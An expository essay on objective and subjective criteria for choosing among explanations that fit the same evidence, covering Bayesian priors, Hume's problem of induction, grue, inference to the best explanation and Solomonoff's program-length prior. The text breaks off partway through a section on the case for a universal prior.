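# Objective and subjective criteria for choosing among explanations

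## Why the evidence alone does not pick one explanation

An agent, which may be a person, a research community or a computer program, observes part of the world and forms hypotheses to explain what it sees. Often several hypotheses fit all its observations but lead to different predictions about what comes next. To predict anything, the agent has to trust some hypotheses more than others.

Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many grounds for choosing among explanations that fit the same evidence, including simplicity, explanatory power and prior plausibility. Some think that there are objective criteria, which hold for any agent whatever its background, while others think that the choice always rests ultimately on beliefs and concepts the agent already had. The dispute arises because observations alone do not single out one explanation, as even a string of ten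 digits can show.

### Ten zeros

An agent watches a source print binary digits, and the first ten are all zeros. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares the hypothesis that the source prints zeros forever with the hypothesis that it prints ten zeros and then ones forever. We can add a third hypothesis, that each digit is decided by the toss of a fair coin.

How the hypotheses compare depends on two quantities. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability that the agent gives it before seeing the evidence. Its likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The term "likelihood" is misleading, because a hypothesis with a high likelihood can still be improbable. For example, "A prankster rigged the source to start with exactly ten zeros" has a likelihood of 1, however far-fetched it is.

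"Always zeros" and "ten zeros, then ones" both have a likelihood of 1, since each guarantees the ten zeros the agent saw. The coin has a likelihood of one half to the tenth power, or 1/1,024.

Bayes' theorem, a consequence of the basic rules of probability, combines the two quantities. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of H once the agent has taken E into account. When the agent compares two hypotheses A and B on the same evidence, P(E) appears in both calculations and cancels. What remains is the odds form of the theorem:

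P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(E | A) / P(E | B)) × (P(A) / P(B))

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. After ten zeros, the likelihood ratio for "always zeros" against the coin is 1,024 to 1, so an agent that first thought the coin a hundred times more probable now thinks "always zeros" about ten times more probable. For "always zeros" against "ten zeros, then ones", the ratio is 1 to 1, so the agent's odds between those two stay the same.

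Suppose that two agents both start out 90% confident in the coin and differ only in how they divide the remaining 10%.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of ten zeros | Agent 1 before | Agent 1 after | Agent 2 before | Agent 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zeros | 1 | 9% | 89.2% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 1 | 1% | 9.9% | 9% | 89.2% |
| Fair coin | 1/1,024 | 90% | 0.9% | 90% | 0.9% |

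The agents agree exactly about the coin. Yet Agent 1 now gives another zero a probability of about 90%, and Agent 2 gives it about 10%. Both have applied the theorem correctly. Sober's *No Model, No Inference* gives the general rule that if one hypothesis ends up more probable than another, it must have had the higher likelihood, the higher prior or both. When the likelihoods are equal, the difference comes entirely from the priors.

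Ten zeros support "always zeros" in the sense that they raise its probability. They also raise the probability of "ten zeros, then ones" by the same factor, about 9.9 for both agents.

A rise of this kind also does not guarantee that another zero has become more probable. Suppose an agent is certain that the source is a fair coin. At the outset, it assigns a probability of about one in a million to the first twenty digits all being zeros. After ten zeros, that probability rises to one in 1,024, but only because half of the run has already occurred. The agent still gives the eleventh digit an even chance of being zero. Sober likewise distinguishes confirming a generalisation from confirming a prediction about the next case, and argues that the prediction needs an assumption linking past cases to future ones.

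### Hume's problem

The problem of induction is whether anything can justify that assumption. Hume gave the classic statement of it in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*. Bread has nourished people every time so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning leads from that past experience to the expectation.

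In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, the step presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, a claim usually called the Uniformity Principle. Hume recognised two kinds of argument that might support it. Demonstrative arguments, such as proofs in geometry, establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that nature changes course. Hume's example is a body that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Arguments from experience all rely on the assumption that the future will conform to the past, so using one to support the Uniformity Principle is circular.

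Both halves of the dilemma apply to the digits. The first ten digits are consistent with the eleventh being a one. And an agent that defends "always zeros" by pointing out that unbroken patterns have usually continued is relying on another pattern, which might also be about to break.

Hume thought that such inferences come from custom, a habit of mind, rather than from reasoning. He did not advise anyone to stop making them, and he thought people could hardly help it.

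One reply to Hume is that even if no proof can show that the next loaf will nourish, a proof might show that it probably will. Bayes' theorem seems suited to this because the theorem itself is beyond dispute. Henderson's survey of these attempts is discouraging, however. The calculation needs a prior and a model of how the data arise, and most philosophers have given up looking for a prior that reason alone dictates. The mathematics does show precisely where Hume's assumption enters, which is through these inputs.

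### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science call this gap underdetermination, meaning that the evidence available at a given time may not be enough to determine what to believe in response to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Evidence can be very informative and still leave a choice open, just as ten zeros nearly rule out the coin without counting against the other two hypotheses.

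The entry distinguishes two forms of underdetermination. Holist underdetermination concerns failed predictions. A theory yields predictions only with the help of background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether to give up the theory or one of the assumptions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, questioned the assumed number of planets, and found Neptune. They also proposed a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Contrastive underdetermination arises when the same evidence supports several rival theories, as in the example of the ten zeros.

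More data will rule out some explanations but won't leave only one. The eleventh digit will refute either "always zeros" or "ten zeros, then ones". If it is a zero, however, "eleven zeros, then ones" still fits, and so does every hypothesis with a later switching point. The encyclopedia entry similarly notes that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and that each new point eliminates infinitely many of them and leaves infinitely many. More data may eventually decide between any particular pair of these hypotheses, but some such pair is undecided at every stage.

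There are also pairs of explanations that no observation could ever separate. Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this applies to working science. Scientists seldom just fit curves to points, and many philosophers decline to doubt a good theory until someone produces a serious rival. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories with identical observable consequences can still differ in support, for instance because only one follows from a broader theory that has evidence of its own. This is a fair objection to the claim that all rivals are equally good, but the ten digits still do not single out one explanation. Knowledge about how such sources usually work can favour "always zeros", but that knowledge is then part of the evidence, and the agent still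 needs a reason to extend it to this source.

### Grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit every observation so far, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

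The grue hypothesis has the same structure as "ten zeros, then ones." If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, and the date falls between the tenth and eleventh digits, the grue hypothesis predicts zeros before the date and ones after it. The probabilities match too. Sober points out that both hypotheses about emeralds entail the observations so far, so both have a likelihood of 1, and only a difference in the priors can make green more probable than grue.

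In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, Norton (2004) holds that this part of the riddle predates Goodman. Hume had already noted that bread might stop nourishing, and in 1874 William Stanley Jevons collected numerical patterns that hold for a long stretch and then fail. According to Norton, Goodman added an argument from symmetry. A speaker who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue". Simplicity therefore seems to depend on the language, which weakens the reply most people want to make, that "grue" is an artificial, complicated word with a date built into it.

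Sober himself attributes the preference for green to people's theories about the world. They think that emeralds share a physical structure and that structure fixes colour. This is surely part of how people reason. As Sober acknowledges, these theories also make assumptions about the future, so they don't answer Hume's question, which applies to them too.

### Where the agent enters the choice

If the evidence favors neither "always zeros" nor its rival, choosing between them requires something else, which the agent itself may supply in three places.

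The most basic thing an agent brings to the evidence is its hypothesis set, meaning the explanations it is comparing or is able to formulate. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this set can matter. Laplace assumed that every outcome is an independent draw with the same unknown chance, and that every value of that chance is equally probable beforehand. After n zeros in N digits, the probability that the next digit is a zero is then (n + 1)/(N + 2). For ten zeros out of ten, that gives 11/12, or about 92%. This does not refute "ten zeros, then ones", because Laplace's set does not include a source whose chance of a zero suddenly drops from 100% to 0%. An agent can leave out a hypothesis on purpose, as here, or because nobody has thought of it yet.

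The choice also depends on the description language, the vocabulary or code in which the agent states its hypotheses and judges how simple they are. Neth writes both hypotheses as short Python programs, and the program for "always zeros" is shorter. In a language with different basic operations, the other program could be shorter.

The last of the three is the priors, which alone determined the result in the table above. The three overlap in practice. Leaving a hypothesis out has much the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, and an agent that favours short descriptions gets its priors from its language. It is still useful to distinguish them, because an agent can fix one without changing the others. For example, making the priors even-handed doesn't help if the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

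### Three senses of "objective"

Whether any of this makes the choice subjective depends on what "objective" means, and writers on the subject use that word in at least three senses.

In one sense, a criterion is objective if it gives the same result for every agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes this as freedom from personal bias and uses measurement as the model case. The Eiffel Tower's measured height of 324 metres depends on the choice of units, but not on who measures it. The ratio of 1,024 to 1 against the coin is objective in this sense because agents with very different priors all get the same ratio, provided that they mean the same thing by the two hypotheses.

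In another sense, a criterion is objective if the hypotheses it favours tend to be true. This is close to what the encyclopedia entry calls faithfulness to facts. Agreement does not guarantee it, because people could, as the entry notes, settle every factual dispute by ruling that the person of higher social rank is always right. Similarly, a perfect measure of simplicity would not show whether simpler theories are more likely to be true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* separates that question from whether simplicity can be measured objectively.

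A result is objective in the remaining sense if it is fixed once certain inputs are given. Agent 1 and Agent 2 reach opposite predictions, but each prediction is the only one Bayes' theorem allows given that agent's priors. The philosopher Colin Howson compares Bayesian inference to deductive logic, which determines what follows from a set of premises but leaves the choice of premises to the reasoner. This kind of objectivity leads to agreement only when everyone adopts the same inputs, as they have with the metre.

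In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig suggest replacing the word "objectivity", where possible, with "transparency", "consensus", "impartiality" and "correspondence to observable reality". They sensibly list consensus and correspondence separately, because a method can have either without the other.

Some of the disagreement between the main positions comes from this ambiguity. Philosophers who hold that good explanations are probably true claim a connection to truth. Supporters of Solomonoff prediction, which gives higher priors to data that short computer programs can produce, call its prior "objective", although Neth stresses that it is fixed only relative to a choice of universal computer. A Bayesian who treats priors as personal opinion may deny that any criterion picks the same hypothesis for everyone and still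 insist that there is exactly one right answer given the priors. Two of these people can argue about whether the choice between "always zeros" and "ten zeros, then ones" is objective without contradicting each other.

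## The view that better explanations are more likely to be true

People seldom feel stuck between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, because one of them usually explains it better. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), someone walks into the kitchen in the morning and finds a dirty plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton. The obvious conclusion is that a housemate had a midnight snack. The scene would also fit a burglar stopping to eat or a housemate laying out the crumbs as a trick, but both stories seem contrived.

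Philosophers use the term "inference to the best explanation" (IBE) for inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. Defenders of IBE think that better explanations are more likely to be true. If they are right, an agent can use more than personal opinion to choose between hypotheses with equal likelihoods.

### Harman's argument

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman named IBE in 1965. In his original statement, which Cabrera quotes in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, one reasons from the premise that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other to the conclusion that it is true.

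Harman also argued that ordinary extrapolation is a case of IBE. A person who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey, but only if that explains the sample better than, say, the hypothesis that somebody chose which elephants to show them. Likewise, they may expect another zero after the first ten only if "always zeros" explains those ten better than a prankster does. This is an attractive account of why some runs of past cases deserve to be extended and others don't, but it depends entirely on what makes one explanation better than another.

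Extrapolation also supports only a limited range of conclusions. As Lipton (2000) points out in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, an astronomer might extrapolate from the red-shifted light of one star to that of another, but not to the conclusion that the star is moving away, which nobody has observed. Astronomers believe in the motion because it would explain the red shift. We may even be able to use explanation to choose between theories that make the same predictions. Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's version of the ether theory are such a pair, and philosophers of science generally think Einstein's explains more, mostly because it does without the ether.

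### What makes an explanation better

Harman did not say how to tell which explanation is best. In a 1978 paper, later published in Portuguese as *A melhor explicação* (2017), Paul Thagard called this the main weakness of the thesis and proposed three criteria. Consilience is how much a theory explains, especially across different kinds of fact. Simplicity, in Thagard's sense, means needing few extra assumptions to explain the facts. Analogy means relying on mechanisms already familiar from elsewhere.

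One of Thagard's examples is the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. On the older theory, burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier held that they combine with oxygen, which explains why they gain weight. Defenders of phlogiston could explain the gain too, but they had to suppose that phlogiston had "negative weight", as Thagard notes in a passage quoted in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (Richter 2020). Both theories can be made to fit the weighings, but Lavoisier's needs fewer extra assumptions.

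Other philosophers have drawn up longer lists of explanatory virtues, the features that supposedly make an explanation better. Lipton's list includes scope (explaining more kinds of phenomena), precision, mechanism (showing how the cause works), unification (connecting facts that seemed unrelated) and simplicity. Quine and Ullian add conservatism, which favours hypotheses that don't conflict with existing beliefs, and modesty, which favours hypotheses that claim less. The lists overlap considerably, but philosophers don't always use the same terms in the same way. Thagard uses "consilience" to mean breadth, while Stathis Psillos, another defender of IBE, uses it to mean fit with background knowledge. Some of the virtues also conflict with each other, as modesty and scope do.

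Lipton noticed that "best" is ambiguous. It could mean the likeliest explanation, but "infer the likeliest explanation" is useless as advice because it doesn't tell us how to find that explanation. Lipton therefore takes it to mean the "loveliest" explanation, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. An explanation can be likely without being lovely. For example, "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormative power" is almost certainly true but explains next to nothing. Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, provided that the loveliest explanation is also good enough, since it may only be the best of several poor ones.

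Lipton's main illustration is Ignaz Semmelweis's study of childbed fever in the 1840s. Almost all the women who caught the fever were in one of the hospital's two maternity wards. "Epidemic influences" over the whole district might explain why women fell ill, but not why they fell ill in one ward rather than the other. Semmelweis looked for a difference and found that medical students went straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward. Once the students disinfected their hands, the fever there subsided.

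The explanation that accounted for the contrast gave more understanding and also held up. A critic can reply, as Lipton admits, that the comparison between the wards alone determined which hypothesis was chosen, and that explanation played no part. Lipton answers that scientists' judgements of loveliness and likeliness match too well for coincidence, and that selecting hypotheses for loveliness would explain the match. This is a plausible description of how scientists choose hypotheses, but it does not show that they are right to choose them this way.

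### Whether good explanations are good for everyone

Lipton gave the name "Hungerford's objection" to the worry that loveliness is in the eye of the beholder. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, Walker (2008) draws on Thomas Kuhn to argue that scientists in a field have a common standard because they share a stock of exemplary solutions.

Páez, in *Explanation, Understanding, and Belief Revision*, offers a procedure. Philosophers call a factor "pragmatic" if it involves people's beliefs and interests, and many have wanted to keep such factors out of the theory of explanation. Páez follows Michael Friedman in arguing that something can depend on what people think without varying from one person to the next. A group of experts first settles on the beliefs they share and considers only explanations consistent with them. They average their probabilities for each explanation to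 get its credibility, C. A second probability, M, measures how little the explanation tells them, so a detailed explanation has a low M. The value of the explanation is

V = C − q × M

where q, the group's average boldness, lies between 0 and 1. The experts accept explanations with a positive value and reject those with a negative one.

Suppose a dull explanation has C = 0.95 and M = 0.98, and a daring one has C = 0.3 and M = 0.1. If q is 1, the dull one scores −0.03 and the daring one 0.2, so the group accepts only the daring one. If q is 0.5, the scores are 0.46 and 0.25, and the group accepts both. The evaluation is therefore not arbitrary within the group, and no member can impose a private taste. But the result depends on the group's temperament as well as its shared beliefs, so another group could reach a different one. Páez also concedes that experts will not agree on the value of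 every explanation, and he leaves out the explanations they cannot rank. Objectivity here means agreement within a group, and connecting it to truth would require a separate argument.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch proposes a single criterion instead of a list of criteria. He argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, because every part of it helps to explain and changing one spoils the whole. *Hard-to-Vary Explanations* retells his main example, the seasons. Greek myth blames winter on Persephone's stay in the underworld, but a storyteller could substitute a different god and explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis leaves no such freedom, because it determines which hemisphere has winter and when. *Book Review*, an essay on Deutsch's book, uses the example of a claim that eating 1 kg of grass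 cures a cold. The claim is testable but not worth testing, because nothing in it explains why the dose is 1 kg and not 2.

Deutsch rejects induction, so he does not offer hardness to vary as a way of making theories probable. In his view, which owes much to Karl Popper, people guess at explanations and then try to refute them. If two explanations survive, anyone who relies on one has to choose between them, and hardness to vary is meant to help with that choice.

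Counting variants probably does not pick the same explanation for everyone. In "ten zeros, then ones", the number ten looks adjustable, since it could have been eleven or fifty, while "always zeros" contains no such number. But Goodman's argument from symmetry applies here too. If "zerone" means a digit that is 0 in the first ten places and 1 after that, and "onero" means the reverse, then "ten zeros, then ones" becomes "always zerones", and "always zeros" becomes "ten zerones, then oneros", with an adjustable ten. Counting variants therefore favours a different hypothesis in each language.

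Deutsch could fairly reply that neither hypothesis explains anything, because neither gives a reason why the source prints what it does. A jammed key would be an explanation, and a harder one to vary. But to judge whether a detail contributes to the explanation, an agent has to know something about how keys jam, and it can only list the alternatives it thinks of. A storyteller who had heard of only one god might find the Persephone myth quite hard to vary. Counting variants is also a problem, because the dose of grass could be any of infinitely many amounts. Comparing explanations by their variants therefore requires some way of weighting the variants, which is close to giving them priors.

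A commenter on *The Worldview of David Deutsch* calls Deutsch's criterion a form of Occam's razor, and a more subjective one than program length. Equating it with Occam's razor seems hasty, because "everyone always acts out of self-interest" is short and simple but can be stretched to fit any behaviour. But the commenter is right that the criterion doesn't explain why explanations that meet it should be true.

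### Voltaire's objection

Every virtue on the lists raises the same question of why our world should be the loveliest one possible. Lipton calls this Voltaire's objection, after his satire *Candide*, which mocks the belief that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

Lipton replies that, if Hume was right, the success of any other inductive method would be just as mysterious. This is true, but it shows only that inference to the best explanation is no worse than its rivals in this respect.

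Other defenders appeal to IBE's track record. Richard Boyd argued in the 1980s that scientists rely on accepted theories whenever they design experiments and assess data, and that these methods keep producing accurate new theories. He held that the best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are at least approximately true. Since scientists mostly arrived at those theories by IBE, he concluded that IBE must be reliable.

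Critics point out that this argument is itself an inference to the best explanation (IBE). Psillos replies that an argument may use a rule to support that same rule, so long as using the rule does not guarantee that the argument will support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this reply on an imaginary community that always infers the worst explanation. Its theories fail constantly, and the worst explanation of these failures is that its rule is reliable, so the community concludes that it is. Psillos also requires that nobody have reason to distrust the rule, and the community's failures give it such a reason. But IBE has also failed, as when it led to belief in a non-existent planet near Mercury, and nobody has worked out how many such failures would be reason enough to distrust it.

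It would be more straightforward to count how often good explanations have turned out to be true, but people remember the successful ones. In 1840 William Whewell wrote that no theory with Newton's kind of unifying power had ever later proved false. Newton's own theory proved false in the twentieth century, though a defender can say that it was approximately true. A fair count would also have to include all the elegant theories that scientists dropped and forgot, and Cabrera knows of no detailed study that has tried to do this.

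Richard Swinburne and others instead take it as a basic principle of reason that simplicity is evidence of truth. A basic principle needs no further justification, but calling this one basic gives a doubter no reason to accept it.

Bas van Fraassen takes the objection further in *Laws and Symmetry*. He argues that a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true than a less informative one, so if better explanations are more informative, their quality cannot count in favour of their truth. He is right about cases where one theory is the other with something added, since "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. But McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, reply that better theories often replace their predecessors instead of adding to them, as Newton's laws replaced Kepler's, and that the rule does not apply in those cases. They add that the same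 reasoning would forbid almost any new belief, even the belief that a card drawn at random won't be the king of hearts. Their reply allows for an answer to Voltaire's objection but does not provide one.

### The sure-loss argument

Van Fraassen's other argument is about how IBE could fit with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that Peter is about to toss a die with one of ten possible biases, which give an ace a probability of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. He considers the biases equally probable, so the probability of four aces in a row is about 25.3%. If they occur, the probability of a fifth ace is about 87.2% by Bayes' theorem.

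A preacher now persuades Peter that the 100% bias would explain a run of aces especially well, and so deserves a bonus on top of the probability the theorem gives it. Suppose that with this bonus, Peter will put the probability of a fifth ace at 90% after four aces. A bookmaker who knows this can offer Peter three bets.

1. Before the first toss, Peter sells the bookmaker a ticket for $872. It pays $1,000 if the fifth toss is an ace, and Peter refunds the price if the first four tosses are not all aces.
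2. Also before the first toss, Peter buys a ticket for $7 that pays $28 if the first four tosses are all aces.
3. If the first four tosses are all aces, Peter buys a ticket for $900 that pays $1,000 if the fifth is an ace too.

By Peter's own probabilities at the time, each of these is fair or slightly favourable. Together they lose $7 whatever happens.

| First four tosses | Fifth toss | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
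|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all aces | Any | $0 | −$7 | No bet | −$7 |
| All aces | Ace | −$128 | +$21 | +$100 | −$7 |
| All aces | Not an ace | +$872 | +$21 | −$900 | −$7 |

Peter would lose money because he sells at one price and plans to buy back at a higher one. Van Fraassen concludes that a rule for IBE either agrees with Bayes' theorem and so adds nothing, or makes anyone who follows it incoherent.

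Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms answered that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a gain in another. For example, a bonus rule might bring an agent to the truth faster, which researchers have since tested in simulations. Igor Douven added that whether an agent faces a sure loss depends on its whole package of rules, including the rules for accepting bets, and he described a coherent package that contains a form of IBE. Peter could foresee the buy-back and refuse the first sale. The dispute continues, and in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, Pettigrew (2021) argues against Douven that Bayes' rule is the only rational response to evidence.

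### Explanatory virtues and priors

Peter could also have reached 90% using Bayes' theorem alone, without any risk of a sure loss, if he had given the 100% bias a prior of about 16% instead of 10% and divided the rest equally among the other biases. Many defenders of IBE now accept a compromise along these lines, in which explanatory virtues help to set the priors, and also the likelihoods where these are not obvious, and everything else follows from Bayes' theorem.

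The compromise comes in several versions. Samir Okasha treats explanatory quality as a rule of thumb for people who could otherwise only guess at the probabilities. Jonathan Weisberg gives it a larger role. Some Bayesians want to give competing hypotheses equal priors when there is no reason to favour any of them, but the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose a source prints a string of digits, each either zero or one. The prior probability that all the digits are the same is one half if the options are "all the same" and "not all the same", but two thirds if they are "all zeros", "all ones" and "a mixture". Weisberg suggests that explanatory considerations could show which divisions to use, but admits that it is unclear how they would set the weights when several divisions remain.

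Leah Henderson argued in 2014 that Bayesians don't need to add the explanatory virtues to their calculation, because the virtues emerge from it. The die example shows how this can happen. The 100% bias gives four aces a probability of 1, while "the bias could be any of the ten" gives them only 25.3%. With equal priors, the more definite hypothesis ends up about four times as probable, without any bonus for explaining well. A hypothesis that could have fit almost any outcome gains less support from the actual one, which is close to Deutsch's idea.

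Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, work this idea out in general. For a hypothesis H and observations x₁ to xₙ, which together make up x, they rewrite Bayes' theorem in logarithms, so that its parts add up:

log P(H | x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | H) + log [P(x | H) / Π P(xᵢ | H)] + log P(H) − log P(x)

The first term, "descriptiveness", measures how well H predicts each observation on its own. The second, "co-explanation", measures how well H ties the observations together. Simplicity and other virtues that an agent can assess without data belong to the prior, P(H).

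Suppose one hypothesis is that a fair coin produced a string of digits, and another is that the digits came from a stuck source that prints either all zeros or all ones, with equal chances. Both give each digit, taken singly, a probability of one half, so they are equally descriptive. But the stuck source gives ten zeros a probability of one half, which is 512 times what it would be if the digits were independent. This factor is the stuck source's co-explanation. The coin has no co-explanation because its digits are independent.

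We could instead record each digit after the first as "same as the last one" or "different". The stuck-source explanation predicts every one of these entries with certainty, so its co-explanation disappears and its descriptiveness rises by exactly the same amount. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use a patient's temperature and blood oxygen to illustrate that a change of vocabulary can alter the two virtues separately without changing their total. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the choice of language, but this result doesn't extend to simplicity, which is part of the prior.

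The explanatory virtues have authority of their own only in something like Weisberg's version of the compromise, where they determine which priors are correct. That version therefore faces Voltaire's objection again. In Okasha's version the virtues stand in for probabilities that the agent can't work out, and in Henderson's they are by-products. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a neighbour who, for no reason, assigns the best explanations even higher priors than a follower of Lipton would. A Bayesian who regards all coherent priors as equally good cannot fault the neighbour, or say what difference the advice to take explanation into account would make.

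Cabrera suggests considering the virtues one at a time. Fit with background knowledge raises a hypothesis's prior almost by definition. Needing fewer extra assumptions can also raise it, because each uncertain assumption is another way for the hypothesis to be wrong. Precision, scope and mechanism add content to a hypothesis, which tends to lower its prior, though a precise hypothesis can make up for this with a higher likelihood if its predictions come true. None of these effects depends on how much understanding the hypothesis would provide.

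McCain and Poston think that an explanation can make a probability more secure without raising it much. Suppose that overwhelming statistics already show that smoking causes cancer, and researchers then discover how it does so. The probability that smoking causes cancer may hardly change, but it would now stay high even if part of the data turned out to be fabricated. This added security is a real benefit, but the discovery of a mechanism is also new evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the security comes from the quality of the explanation.

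## The view that program length gives an objective ranking of hypotheses

When two hypotheses have the same likelihood, an agent could give the simpler one a higher prior. To do this consistently, it needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the language it uses. In 1964 the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed such a measure. He treated hypotheses as computer programs and gave shorter programs higher priors.

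*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) traces the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to work out by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Carnap needed a probability for every prediction before seeing any evidence, and he hoped to get it from the structure of a formal language. Solomonoff turned to the theory of computation instead. His proposal is ambitious because it is meant to supply everything the agent would otherwise bring to the evidence: the hypothesis set, the description language and the priors.

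### Hypotheses as programs

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that runs one fixed program. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine, much as a general-purpose computer can run any software. Solomonoff's hypothesis set consists of all programs a universal machine can run. The reference machine is the particular universal machine that the agent uses to run these programs and measure their length.

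The length of programs also gives a measure of how simple a string of digits is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U print it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program that prints the random digits has to contain practically all of them because they have no pattern.

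### Feeding random bits to a universal machine

Solomonoff's prior comes from imagining that the reference machine runs a random program. The machine reads the program from a tape, and a fair coin toss decides each bit. Most programs do nothing useful, but some print an orderly string. The probability that the tape starts with a particular 8-bit program is 1/2⁸, or 1/256, and each additional bit in a program's length halves the probability.

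The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum runs over every program p that makes the machine print x, whether or not the machine then prints more. It leaves out programs that would still print x without their last bits, to avoid counting any program twice.

Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same formula by treating all programs of the same length as equally probable. There are 16,384 strings of 14 bits. If a string begins with an 8-bit program, the other 6 bits can be anything, so 64 of the strings do the same thing. Only one string contains a given 14-bit program. If all the strings are equally probable, the 8-bit program is therefore 64 times as probable as the 14-bit one. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor", the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis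 that fits the data.

Suppose that on some reference machine, "always zeros" takes 8 bits and "ten zeros, then ones" takes 14. The prior odds are then 64 to 1 in favor of "always zeros". Both hypotheses guarantee the ten zeros that the agent saw, so seeing them doesn't change the odds.

The fair-coin hypothesis is also a program. It copies the rest of the random tape to the output, and the instruction to do this might be only 5 bits long. If these three were the only hypotheses, the calculation would go as follows.

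| Hypothesis | Program length | Prior weight | Likelihood of ten zeros | Probability after ten zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zeros | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 97.7% |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Fair coin | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | 0.8% |

The coin starts out eight times as probable as "always zeros" because its program is shorter, but after ten zeros, "always zeros" is more probable. The agent now gives another zero a probability of about 98%.

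The full sum also covers "eleven zeros, then ones" and infinitely many other programs, but the shortest program that prints a string usually contributes a large part of the total. The coding theorem makes this precise for a version of the prior that counts only programs that stop after printing x. As *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains, the negative logarithm of that prior is K, the Kolmogorov complexity of x, give or take a constant. People therefore often describe Solomonoff's prior as 2 to the power of minus K, though this is only approximately right for programs that may keep printing.

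### Changing the reference machine

A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so the prior seems to depend on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Suppose that U and V are both universal machines. Since U can imitate V, there is an interpreter, a program for U that makes it run programs written for V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x. The shortest U-program can't be longer than that, and the same argument works in the other direction. So for every string x,

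|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. It depends on the machines but not on x. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered this independently in the 1960s.

The theorem is reassuring for long strings. If c is 1,000 bits, the complexity of a random string of a million bits can differ between two machines by only about 0.1%. But the theorem doesn't settle which hypothesis about a string of ten zeros is simpler. Even with interpreters of just 6 bits, another machine could give "always zeros" a length of 14 bits and "ten zeros, then ones" a length of 8, which would turn odds of 64 to 1 in favour of "always zeros" into 64 to 1 against. A difference of 1,000 bits would allow the prior odds to change by a factor with about 300 digits.

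Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of the choices matters. If we choose two machines first, the complexity per digit becomes the same on both as strings get longer, but if we start with one particular string, we can then choose two machines on which its complexity differs by any amount.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They call this a "philosophical nuisance", since somebody would have to build the string into the machine on purpose. They would exclude such machines as unnatural, but concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural one.

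### The case for a universal prior

Many people in the field still describe the measure as objective. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, in the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, call low complexity an "objective and absolute" definition of simplicity. Marcus Hutter calls it a "universal objective measure" in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011). Their case rests both on the invariance theorem and on the fact that the prior avoids some problems that affect other attempts at an impartial prior.

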